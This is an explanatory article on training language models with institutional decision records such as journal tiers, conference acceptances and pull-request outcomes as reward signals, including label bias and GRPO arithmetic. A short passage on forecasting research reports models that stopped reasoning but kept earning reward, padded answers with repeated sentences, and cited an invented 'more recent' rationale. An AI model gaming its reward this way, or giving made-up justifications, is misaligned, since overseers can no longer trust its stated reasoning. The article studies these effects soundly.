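# Institutional decision records as reward signals for language models

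## How an institution's decisions become a training signal

Institutions that judge other people's work or requests keep records of their decisions. A patent office records whether it granted an application, a bank whether it approved a loan, and a conference whether it accepted a paper. A *decision record* is an institution's stored note of the outcome of a submitted case, such as granted, refused, withdrawn or closed. Researchers have started to use these records to train language models because they contain a large amount of expert judgment that someone else has already paid for.

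A dataset builder first converts each record into a *label*, usually 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. In *reinforcement learning*, the training procedure adjusts a model towards outputs that receive a higher *reward*, a number that rates how good each output is. Sometimes the reward comes directly from the label. In other set-ups it comes from a *reward model*, a second model that researchers train on many labels to score outputs nobody has labelled.

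### Why anyone wants the records

Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer. A computer can run the tests that come with software and compare a mathematical result with the known solution. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) credits training that rewards correct answers with much of that year's progress in mathematics and coding, and notes lower success on realistic workplace tasks. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* also reports the largest gains where answers are easy to verify.

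In most professional work, no test can be run against a conclusion. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of explaining a change in a company's profit, where the answer depends on the accounting basis and on how the analyst treats each adjustment. Experts therefore still write most training tasks in law and finance by hand. The paper's method creates a check by using two AI agents. The first builds an analysis from quoted evidence, and the second must reach the same conclusions from that evidence without seeing the first agent's analysis. The system writes the question only after the two agree. Training on verified solutions to 400 such tasks raised one model's pass rate on 75 unseen tasks from 6.7% to 21.3%. The method takes a lot of computation, with a median of 24.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per finished task, and it works only for questions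 whose answer follows from a fixed body of evidence.

No automatic check can settle whether an untested research idea is worth pursuing. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that the publication record can serve as a training signal here because, although single reviewers are noisy, a field selects and rejects work repeatedly and the results accumulate in its journals. They treat a journal's rank only as a proxy for quality. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that even where automatic checks exist, they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. For example, tests can show that a program runs, but not that anyone would want to maintain it.

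### Found and elicited judgments

When answers can't be checked automatically, companies usually ask people instead. They pay raters to choose between two answers, or hire specialists to write down what a good answer contains. These are *elicited* judgments. A decision record holds a *found* judgment, one that somebody had already made for their own purposes.

A large advantage of elicitation is control. The researcher chooses the cases, shows every rater the same information, and can give one case to several raters to see how far they agree. But each judgment costs money, which *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason for looking elsewhere. Elicitation also tends to rely on few people. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a method in which a small group of specialists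 shapes the scoring rubric used as the reward, and warns that any blind spot of theirs can spread into the trained model. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, also object that people under observation tend to give the reasons they can put into words, which may not be the reasons they decide by.

Found judgments avoid these problems. Editors and examiners make hundreds of thousands of decisions with something at stake. But researchers lose control over the judgments, and Spangher and colleagues concede that found labels are sometimes poor proxies. They had data on individual raters only for peer review, so elsewhere they could not separate a community's shared preference from variation between its members.

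Their dataset, CreativePreferences, supplies many of the examples below. It holds 2.8 million texts from seven fields (software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour) and defines 42 tasks in which a model reads a text and predicts what people did with it. There are three kinds of label. A gatekeeper verdict is a decision-maker's yes or no to a submitted item, such as a conference's decision on a paper. An expert pick singles out a few winners from a pool, as a prize jury does. A community vote adds up many people's reactions, such as upvotes or citations. The headline count of 317 million judgments is easy to misread because all but 16 million are vote and engagement totals, and a few labels come from a model's assessment of similarity rather than a human verdict. The most useful part for present purposes is an audit table that lists, for each task, who decided,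 which candidates they chose from, what they knew, and which selection effects apply. Selection effects are distortions that arise because the recorded cases are not a random sample of the cases one wants to learn about.

### From case to label

Between a piece of work and its label lie seven steps, and a case can drop out or change sides at each of them.

1. *Someone submits the case.* Work that its author never sends in leaves no entry.
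2. *The submitter pursues it.* Applicants run out of money, miss deadlines or lose interest. In patent archives especially, a label can end up marking the stage that a case had reached and nothing about its merits.
3. *Somebody decides.* That person usually knows more than the text contains. When a programmer proposes a change to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub (a "pull request"), the maintainers who merge or close it also see who the author is, and their priorities that month matter as well as the code.
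4. *A clerk or a program records the outcome under a code.* Spangher and colleagues found 66 pull requests whose titles announced that a bot named Bors had merged them, and which nevertheless carried the label "rejected". Presumably the bot had put the code in by its own route and the status field never changed.
5. *The institution publishes the entry, or keeps it, or deletes it.* For one fiction forum on Reddit, Spangher and colleagues list 333,834 comments that moderators removed. They had recovered the original text of 414. Many conferences likewise publish only what they accepted.
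6. *A researcher harvests it.* To learn which press releases newspapers picked up, someone has to match releases to articles, and a release whose article the matching missed looks like one that editors ignored.
7. *The dataset builder applies a rule.* For one set of answers from a mathematics forum, the rule for a 1 was that the asker had accepted the answer and that it had a score of at least three. An accepted answer with a score of two therefore counts as a negative.

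Lending adds a break after the decision, since a bank can observe repayment only from the people it lent to.

The chance that a case turns up in the data as a positive is the product of these steps, each taken on condition that the case survived the ones before:

P(positive) = P(submitted) × P(pursued) × P(approved) × P(coded as approval) × P(published) × P(harvested) × P(labelled 1)

Merit can affect several of the factors, but only the third is supposed to measure it. In an example with invented numbers, two submitted applications have equal merit, so a decider would approve either with probability 0.6. Applicant A has a patient law firm and files in an office with tidy records, while Applicant B has neither advantage.

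| Step | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pursued to a decision | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Approved | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coded as approval | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Published | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harvested | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labelled 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Appears as a positive** | **0.486** | **0.216** |

If the builder gives a 0 to every case that does not appear as a positive, A gets a 1 and B gets a 0 about 38% of the time, while the reverse happens about 11% of the time. Anyone comparing the two labels would conclude that A was the better application.

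How much harm this does depends on whether the text reveals the difference between A's kind of application and B's. If nothing in the wording distinguishes them, a model that takes in only the text cannot learn the gap, and the unequal steps act as noise, which a larger archive averages out. But if A's law firm writes in a recognisable style, the style predicts the label, and training will reward the model for using it. A larger archive then reinforces the error.

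### Two uses of the same archive

Labels can enter training in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, a model learns to judge cases from the archive by predicting the recorded decision and earning a reward for matching it. In the second, a model learns a role closer to an applicant's. It writes new work, a reward model trained on the archive scores that work, and the writing model learns to score higher.

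Tong and colleagues used a record both as a direct reward and to train a reward model, although their record was citation counts, not an institution's decisions. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the record and 0 otherwise. The larger of their two main judges improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy on pairs it had not trained on. They then used the judge as a reward model. A second language model read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, the judge compared the ideas with one another, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

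Gong and colleagues stay with the first use. In all eight of their fields, they used *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples paired with the correct answer. The model sees a short research pitch, and the correct answer is a single token naming the tier of the journal that published the work. They also tried reinforcement learning in one field, management, where its performance levelled off below that of the more direct supervised method.

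The two uses need different evidence. Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its predictions with held-out records, even if people dispute the labels. A newly written idea has no record or citations to compare with, so Tong and colleagues had to rely on an ensemble of evaluators to compare their trained idea-writer with the untrained version. Using the judge as a reward model also moves the writer towards whatever the judge scores highly, which can be very different from the human-written texts on which the judge's accuracy was measured. An accurate judge is therefore some reason to try training a writer with it, but weak evidence that the training has worked.

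### The arithmetic of training

Three formulas cover most of the training that uses decision records. For a single case with label *y* (1 or 0), to which the model assigns a probability *p* of approval, the standard penalty is the cross-entropy:

loss = −( y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) )

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statistical survey, gives this form for reward models that learn from right-or-wrong outcomes. With *p* = 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the label is 1 and 1.61 if it is 0. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when *p* equals the share labeled 1. That share is 0.486 for applications like A above and 0.216 for those like B. The loss contains no term for the 0.6 that the two groups have in common. Gong and colleagues' version for four tiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to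 the correct tier, so an evenly spread guess gives a loss of log 4, or 1.39.

The second formula works on pairs. The reward model gives each item a score *s*, and the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred item and the other:

loss = −log σ( s(preferred) − s(other) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap into a probability that the first item wins. A gap of 1 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 1.31. In Lambert's account, the two items are answers to the same prompt. Archives rarely contain such pairs. Two patent applications don't answer a shared prompt, so the builder has to make them comparable, as Tong and colleagues did by matching field and date. Without the right match, the pairwise loss can train the model to score items differently because of incidental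 features of the pipeline. For example, if the text lets a model tell the two kinds of application apart, training on pairs like A and B would settle at a gap of about 1.23 in favour of A.

Reinforcement learning usually adds a third step. In group relative policy optimisation, the method that Tong and colleagues use, the model answers the same question several times, and the procedure rates each answer against the rest of its group:

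advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. (The full method also limits how far one step can move the model and penalises drift from its starting point.)

Suppose a model sees a pull request and predicts its outcome four times, answering "merged" three times and "closed" once. If the recorded outcome is "merged", the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so each "merged" answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the "closed" answer gets −1.73. But if this is one of the pull requests that Bors merged and the data list as rejected, the rewards become 0, 0, 0 and 1. Every advantage then changes sign, so the three correct answers get −0.58 each and the incorrect one gets +1.73.

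The false record also produces an update of exactly the same size as the true one would have. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for 0/1 rewards the standard deviation sets the size of the update. With *k* rewarded answers out of *G*, it equals √(k(G − k)) / G, which is the same for one in four as for three in four. When the answers all agree, it is zero and the model learns nothing from that case. A model that is right nine times in ten will give four unanimous answers about 66% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on the cases where the model's answers differ. In mathematics those are the problems at the edge of its ability, but in an archive they probably include many cases where the decision depended on something outside the text, and those cases have the least trustworthy labels.

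When a judge compares new pieces of work with each other, the advantages from the same formula depend only on how the pieces compare within the group. Four ideas need six comparisons. If the judge ranks them consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether all four ideas are excellent or worthless.

### Measuring agreement with the record

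Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome dominates an archive. In Spangher and colleagues' data for mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, maintainers merged 94% of the pull requests, so a program that always answers "merged" is right 94% of the time. The common alternative is the *AUC*, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two approved cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two refused ones score 0.5 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gets 1.0 and chance gives 0.5, which is also what the program that always answers "merged" gets, because all its scores tie.

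Spangher and colleagues treat any AUC above 0.5 as signal. On the accepted answers of the mathematics forum, automatic correctness checks reached at most 0.55, while written criteria such as the absence of logical jumps reached 0.65 to 0.66. These results are informative about what askers accept, but any flaw in the labels as a measure of merit is also a flaw in the AUC. Suppose half the applications in an archive resemble A, half resemble B, and all have equal merit. A model that only told the two kinds apart would reach an AUC of 0.65.

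## Journal tiers as a teacher of research judgment

Reviewers often reach different verdicts on the same manuscript. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between reviewers was 0.17 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Academic fields nevertheless rank their journals by prestige in a fairly stable order. Gong and colleagues' study relies on many noisy verdicts together forming a standard that a model can learn, even though no single reviewer could state it.

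The arithmetic of averaging supports only part of this. If two reviewers' scores correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability (its expected correlation with the average of another *n* reviewers) of

reliability = n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Kappa is not a correlation, but if we take 0.17 as a rough value for *r*, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.38, and reaching 0.80 takes about twenty. Journals rarely ask more than a handful, so the verdict on any one article is noisy, and a strong signal has to come from regularities across thousands of articles. Averaging removes only the errors that reviewers don't share. If most reviewers in a field like elaborate theory sections, pooling their verdicts preserves that preference, and a model trained on the result cannot separate it from merit.

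### From article to pitch to tier

Gong and colleagues wanted a model to judge ideas, so they had a large language model reduce each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words covering the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution. They instructed the rewriting model to leave out results, authors and journal, to keep the authors' exact terminology, and not to improve weak framing.

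The authors say in the main text that they also removed methods, but the extraction instructions call for the approach, and the sample pitches contain it. One describes an experiment on how recruiters react to gaming skills on a résumé, including its two-by-two design and its comparison group of volleyball players. Another mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. The models' input therefore includes some information about how ambitious the data collection was, which is part of what reviewers weigh.

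Each article is labeled with the tier of the journal that published it, regardless of what anyone thought of the article itself. In management, the research team sorted 19 journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited) based on its own knowledge of the field. In the other seven fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation figures and the journal lists that tenure committees use.

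The team trained models separately for each field, with training sets ranging from 2,094 pitches in sociology to 5,593 in economics. They used three small models in every field and added the larger GPT-4.1 in management. They tested the models on 120 pitches in management and 200 in each other field, divided equally among the four tiers and drawn from articles that appeared after June 2025. They counted the tier name to which a model gave the highest probability as its prediction. Training three models in all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours of computing on a data-centre chip.

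| Field | Training pitches | Best tuned model | Best untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

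Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. All 24 small tuned models beat their untuned versions, by 35 percentage points on average. The amount of training data doesn't explain how the fields rank, since psychology comes first with fewer than half as many pitches as economics.

### Editors, frontier models and the same pitches

Management is the only field with human ratings. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, which gave about three ratings per pitch. Their majority vote was correct on the tier for 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tied vote. A panel of 174 junior researchers reached 40.8% with about 21 ratings per pitch. Eleven frontier models from March 2026 averaged 31.1%. The best tuned model, Qwen3-4B, reached 59.2% and takes about an hour to train on one chip.

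The ties don't account for the gap. On the same 89 pitches, a combination of two tuned models scored 62.9%. But the models were trained to predict journal tiers, while the editors were asked to rate the quality of each idea by its novelty and usefulness. The models had also seen 4,479 labelled examples, and the editors had seen none. An editor who thinks that *Leadership Quarterly* (fair) publishes ideas as good as those in *Personnel Psychology* (strong) scores lower for that opinion, while a tuned model has learned the ranking behind the labels. The result shows that training on the labels helps a model predict them. Comparing judgment would require giving the editors a few hundred labelled pitches to practise on.

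Gong and colleagues also gave the frontier models no examples, because examples would carry noise from writing quality and reviewer fit, but the thousands of training pitches carry the same noise. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), both fine-tuning and a few worked examples in the prompt improved agreement with human judgments, so giving the frontier models examples might have narrowed the gap.

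In a second management test, models chose the better of two pitches. GPT-4.1 was right on 76.0% of 300 pairs before any tuning and on 84.3% after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best frontier model on the four-tier test with 38.8%, got 77.3% of the pairs right. Untuned models could already put pitches in roughly the right order, but they used the four-tier scale badly. Six of the eleven models never answered "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into one tier. Much of the gain on the four-tier test therefore probably comes from learning where this study draws the boundaries between tiers. The eight-point improvement on pairs is more relevant for training a writer, because group-relative methods use only comparisons between outputs.

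### Confidence, shorter pitches and older records

Even a modestly accurate judge would be useful if it were less confident when wrong, because people could check the doubtful cases. The tuned models gave higher probabilities to their correct answers than to their wrong ones in every field, with an average difference of 0.067 in management and 0.237 in psychology. Their accuracy averaged 94.6% on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. The editors' confidence had no reliable relation to whether they were right.

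These subsets are small. A tenth of the management test is 12 pitches, and a model that gets all 12 right could still have a true accuracy of about 74% (the lower end of a 95% interval). The probabilities are also less trustworthy than the ordering. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by band size. GPT-4.1-nano, the best calibrated of the small models, averaged 0.092 across fields. Qwen3-4B had an error of 0.358 in management, where it was the most accurate model. Since its accuracy there was 59.2%, that error would be consistent with an average confidence of about 95%.

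Calibration doesn't show whether a model is judging the research or recognising the journal. A model that had learned to recognise journals could also be well calibrated, because it would be most confident on the pitches that make their journal easy to identify.

The authors replaced the full pitch with a summary of 40 to 60 words to test whether the models relied on the pitch's wording. GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, and GPT-4.1-nano from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model evidently doesn't need the full theoretical framing. But a short summary still states the topic in the authors' own terms. The summary of the résumé experiment, for example, still mentions gaming, team sports and "perceived hirability", so a model that judged by subject matter would also pass this test.

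Standards can also change over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent test, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles answered "exceptional" about 50% more often than it should have. Gong and colleagues conclude that the signal persists but the standard for publication rises, because leading journals receive more submissions and accept a smaller share, and so reject ideas they would once have accepted.

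That may be right, but the older training set was also a quarter smaller, and subjects that only the leading journals covered in 2015 may have spread to the rest. The explanation matters for rewards because if the bar rose equally for all work, every score would fall together, and a method that compares outputs within a group would be unaffected. But if subjects have moved between journals, the ranking is out of date. Testing the older model on pairs could distinguish these cases.

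### Why written reasoning scored lower

The supervised models output a tier directly. The management models that Gong and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning first, and they reached only 40.3%. The researchers' explanation is that research judgment is tacit, meaning people exercise it without being able to put it into words, and that a model loses what it has learned from examples when it has to write out its reasoning before answering.

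The reward design suggests more ordinary causes. An answer earned 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for anything further away. It earned nothing if the tier implied by the reasoning differed from the final answer:

reward = (1 if reasoning and answer agree, otherwise 0) × (1, 0.3 or 0)

Partial credit favours the middle of the scale. A model that gives every tier equal probability expects a reward of 0.325 for answering "exceptional", which has one neighbouring tier, and 0.40 for answering "strong", which has two. The middle can still win when the model considers another tier more likely. If it gives a pitch a 40% chance of being exceptional, 35% of being strong and 25% of being fair, "exceptional" has an expected reward of 0.505 and "strong" has 0.545. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so training with this reward, unlike training with the supervised loss, pushed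 the model towards middle-tier answers that lowered its test score.

The models were also scored differently. Supervised models were scored on their single most probable tier, and reasoning models on their average accuracy over eight sampled answers. If a model gave the right tier a probability of 0.5 on every pitch and split the rest among the other three, it would score 100% by the first method and 50% on average by the second.

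If the model got a training pitch right in fewer than a fifth of its trial answers, the training prompt also included a hint written with knowledge of the correct tier. The test prompts had no hints, so on the hardest training pitches the model had practised arguing from a clue that it would not have at test time.

Accuracy also came close to the supervised level whenever the reasoning and the answer agreed. This seems to conflict with the idea that the judgment can't be put into words, although agreement may be more common on easy pitches. A fair test would start both methods from the same model, reward only exact matches, and read out the answers the same way.

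### Forecasting which idea works

Training on written reasoning also did worse than training directly on labels when the labels were measured facts, which suggests that tacit judgment is not the obstacle. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that AI papers had compared on the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The label records which method won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data. Training directly on the labels raised accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%. When they trained it instead on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the correct label, accuracy was 48.0%.

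Those labels don't depend on an editor's taste, but written reasoning still did much worse. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model whose accuracy starts near chance writes unsound arguments even when it happens to reach the right answer.

Reinforcement learning can correct much of this. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the right winner in both orders, so random guessing gets 25%. Their eight-billion-parameter model reached 77.1% with direct training and 71% to 73% in most of the runs with reasoning and reinforcement learning. On the test pairs that Wen and colleagues had assembled, however, the best reasoning model beat the direct one by 67.5% to 63.4%. Reasoning also did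 better on benchmarks from outside language processing, by 49.1% to 45.7%. Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning with written reasoning and citation labels to raise a small model's score from 58.1% to 77.3%. These results suggest that the 40.3% in management came from one weak set-up.

Good accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning contributes to the answers, though. In one run by Mule and colleagues, the model gradually stopped reasoning but still received reward for its answers. After they penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Another model began justifying its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

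Measured labels have a second advantage over journal tiers. Both ideas in a pair address the same goal, so the subject alone can't identify the winner. Wen and colleagues also tested for other shortcuts. They added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference, and had a language model propose hundreds of superficial features that might separate winners from losers. Across the 289 features they kept, the predicting model's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it pointed to the loser. The model relied somewhat on such features, but usually picked the winner even when they pointed to the loser.

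The tests against human specialists and on new ideas used much smaller samples. On 45 pairs from language research, the system got 29 right and the majority vote of five specialists got 22. On unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, it got 21 of 33 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time. A benchmark result is also a narrower measure than an editor's judgment, because a method can outperform others without being of interest to anyone.

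### Quality or journal identity

Gong and colleagues' main inference is that the tuned models learned something other than surface cues. They argue that if such cues revealed the tier, untuned models would have found them, but untuned models performed close to chance.

This doesn't follow, because a pitch can contain an obvious cue that an untuned model hasn't learned to associate with a journal tier. Suppose every sociology pitch about tourism came from a limited-tier journal. An untuned model asked about scholarly contribution would have no reason to rate those pitches lower, but a few dozen labelled examples would teach it to. A model can also score near chance despite having learned a good deal that is relevant, as the test on pairs showed. In five of the eight fields, untuned Qwen3-4B scored exactly 25.0%, which is what a model gets on a balanced test by giving the same answer every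 time.

The journal lists offer many cues to a pitch's tier, including its subject and article type. The authors define the limited tier to include regional and specialised outlets, so in some fields the tier depends partly on subject. In psychology it includes *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. In sociology it includes two tourism journals, which the authors flagged as a poor match for the field. Two of the four exceptional-tier journals in psychology mainly publish reviews, and a pitch for a review article is easy to tell from one for an experiment.

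The errors in economics fit this explanation. The best model there was right 97% of the time when it answered "fair" and 91% when it answered "limited", but 64% when it answered "exceptional" and 48% when it answered "strong". The fair and limited tiers hold journals on health economics, economic history, agriculture and insurance mathematics. The exceptional tier consists of five general journals, and most of the strong tier consists of leading specialist journals that cover many of the same subjects. The gap in quality between the top two tiers may also be smaller, so the pattern is only suggestive.

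The wording of the pitches could also help the model predict the journal's decision. The pitches keep the authors' terminology and come from published articles, which authors have usually revised to satisfy the journal's reviewers. Some of the text is therefore a result of that decision.

Gong and colleagues encountered this problem. When one variant of their prompt described the tiers by listing well-known journals, the frontier models began to go through the lists and match each pitch to a family of venues by style and topic. They treated this as leakage and excluded the variant from their main comparison. The untuned models still performed worse than the tuned ones with this prompt, so recognising a venue is not easy without training. But fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pitches provides that training, even when the journal's name is hidden.

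Models trained in management also did poorly in the other seven fields, where GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% and the three smaller models averaged between 32.4% and 33.3%. In psychology, the management-trained version of Qwen3-30B scored 30.0%, slightly below the untuned model's 31.5%. Perhaps good judgment is specific to a field, but the same pattern would appear if the models had memorised the habits of 19 management journals.

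The supplement points out that execution, writing, the choice of reviewers and editorial discretion all affect where an article appears, so even a perfect judge of ideas could not predict every tier. This argument about label noise counts against the paper's own interpretation. The supplement gives no figure for the resulting ceiling on accuracy, and infers that it is high in psychology and low in public administration largely from the accuracies it is meant to explain.

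A simple model shows what the psychology result would require. Suppose the idea alone settles the tier in a share *q* of cases, and luck picks among the four tiers in the rest. The best possible accuracy is then

ceiling = q + (1 − q) / 4

Reaching 85.5% requires *q* to be at least 0.81. An idea summarised in 150 words, without its results, would then have to determine the journal's tier four times out of five, even though reviewers barely agree with one another. It seems more likely that the pitch often reveals which journal would publish such a study.

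Several tests could distinguish between the two explanations. The easiest is a *group split*, which puts all of a journal's articles in either the training data or the test data. Management has six exceptional journals, so a model could train on four and be tested on pitches from the other two. Its accuracy should mostly hold if it has learned what good ideas look like, but fall towards chance if it has learned to recognise journals instead.

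Matching pairs by subject would be a stricter test, because it would compare pitches on nearly the same question from journals in different tiers. Tong and colleagues ran similar controls on citations, and their trained judges still beat the untuned models by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by author and institution or by topic. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired accepted and rejected conference submissions from the same research area. The best of 23 existing evaluators preferred the accepted submission only 62.8% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a model trained for the task. These figures are for computer-science papers and don't carry over directly, but they are well below the 84.3% that the tuned model reached on management pairs not matched by subject.

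Neither test would supply the cases missing from the archive. Every pitch in the study comes from an article that some journal accepted, so "limited" means an article published in a lesser journal. An article that three leading journals rejected before a fourth accepted it appears only as a success at the fourth, and one that its authors gave up on doesn't appear at all. The record therefore contains no examples of ideas that nobody would publish, and a model trained on it must give even a worthless proposal one of four grades that all stand for publication. The most direct evidence would be submission histories showing which manuscripts a single journal accepted and which it refused, because the journal would then be the same for every case. Editorial offices hold these records but seldom release them.

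## Conference acceptances and the missing rejections

Unlike most journals, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning venue, makes rejected papers public. It posts every submission on a public website, OpenReview, with its reviews, scores and final decision. Researchers who want to train models on reviewers' judgments therefore use ICLR as their standard source of data.

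*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages of peer review: submission, review, the authors' rebuttal, discussion, a meta-review that draws the reviews together, and the decision. Three or four reviewers and a meta-reviewer typically judge each paper (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026, *PaperScorer*).

The reviewers' scores largely determine whether a paper is accepted. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) reports that a simple threshold on the ratings reproduces 91% of ICLR's decisions from 2021 to 2025, while the language model GPT-5, given the same ratings, reproduces 86%. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), the average score predicts the decision with an AUC of 0.955. *The Review Lottery* (2026) finds an AUC of 0.933 on 28,476 papers. It also finds that disagreement between reviewers lowers a paper's chances. Most of the luck in a decision must therefore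 enter earlier, when the conference assigns the reviewers and they settle on their scores.

An open archive can still produce false labels. ICLR recorded its 2019 decisions inside the meta-reviews, and the program that collected the data for *When Should Humans Step In?* missed them. It labelled all 1,417 papers as rejected, although the conference had accepted 502, and the researchers had to collect the decisions again. Konan and colleagues left out 2024 because that year's accepted papers were available only in their final published form, and a model could have recognised acceptance from the formatting.

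ICLR also has no verdict on some submissions, because authors can withdraw a paper after reading its reviews. Both *PaperScorer* and *Decoupling Scores and Text* exclude papers that didn't complete the review process. If authors mostly withdraw papers with poor reviews, the remaining rejected papers are better than the typical unsuccessful submission, and training data built from them contains few of the worst papers.

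### What missing rejections do

NeurIPS and ICML, the other two large general conferences in the field, publish a rejected paper only if its authors opt in. Spangher and colleagues put the share of rejections that become public at about 5%. The rest are *missing negatives*, refused cases that never reach the archive. They distort the acceptance rate that a dataset builder sees. If a conference accepts 26% of its submissions and publishes 5% of its rejections, then

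recorded acceptance rate = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.05 × 0.74) = 0.88

In Spangher and colleagues' pooled corpus, recorded acceptance rates run from 0.24 for ICLR to 0.97 for ICML, so the venue alone predicts acceptance with an AUC of 0.819. AUC is the probability that a random accepted paper ranks above a random rejected one, with ties counted as half. If a corpus contained equal numbers of papers from two venues with those extreme rates, 80% of accepted papers would come from the high-rate venue and 96% of rejected papers from the low-rate one, and ranking papers by venue would give an AUC of 0.88.

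A model can use this without seeing the venue's name, because any subject or phrase that is more common at ICML becomes a sign of acceptance. If the model is then used as a reward model, a writing model could raise its reward by imitating ICML papers, even though ICML is about as hard to get into as the other venues.

Spangher and colleagues removed the problem by keeping only ICLR papers and controlling for the year. This lowered the AUC by about 0.02 (from 0.679 to 0.658), and the advantage of written criteria over automatic checks barely changed (0.056 before and 0.057 after). The model they trained directly on titles and abstracts reached 0.751. They warn against comparing that with the roughly 0.77 they had obtained on the pooled corpus, because part of that score came from recognising venues.

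Discarding the other conferences wastes a lot of data. A builder could keep them and correct the odds of acceptance instead. If a conference publishes only 5% of its rejections, the recorded odds are 20 times too high, so the builder would divide them by 20. This works only if the published rejections are a random sample of all rejections. But authors who agree to make a rejected paper public probably think more highly of it than authors who refuse, and dividing by a single factor doesn't correct for that.

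### Learning from acceptances alone

For most venues, a dataset builder has a list of accepted papers and a large pool of other papers whose outcomes are unknown. Konan and colleagues built such a dataset from the preprint server arXiv, matching paper titles against conference proceedings to find the acceptances. If a paper used a conference's template but didn't appear in its proceedings, they labelled it an "implied reject". Some of those papers were probably never submitted, and others may have been accepted under a new title that the matching missed.

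Statisticians call this *positive-and-unlabelled* data. The standard treatment starts from one assumption, which is that every true positive has the same probability *c* of getting into the record. Negatives never get in, so a paper with text *x* can be recorded only by being positive first:

P(recorded | x) = P(recorded | positive, x) × P(positive | x) = c · P(positive | x)

A model trained to separate recorded papers from all others learns the left-hand side. Dividing its output by *c* gives the probability the builder wants.

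Suppose 1,000 papers use a conference's template, the conference accepted 400 of them, and title matching finds 80% of those. The dataset has 320 positives and 680 supposed negatives, 80 of which are really acceptances. A model trained on these labels gives a paper with a true acceptance probability of 0.6 a score of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it wrongly predicts rejection. Dividing by 0.8 restores the 0.6. Every score shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the order of the papers unchanged, so a reward that only compares papers with each other needs no correction.

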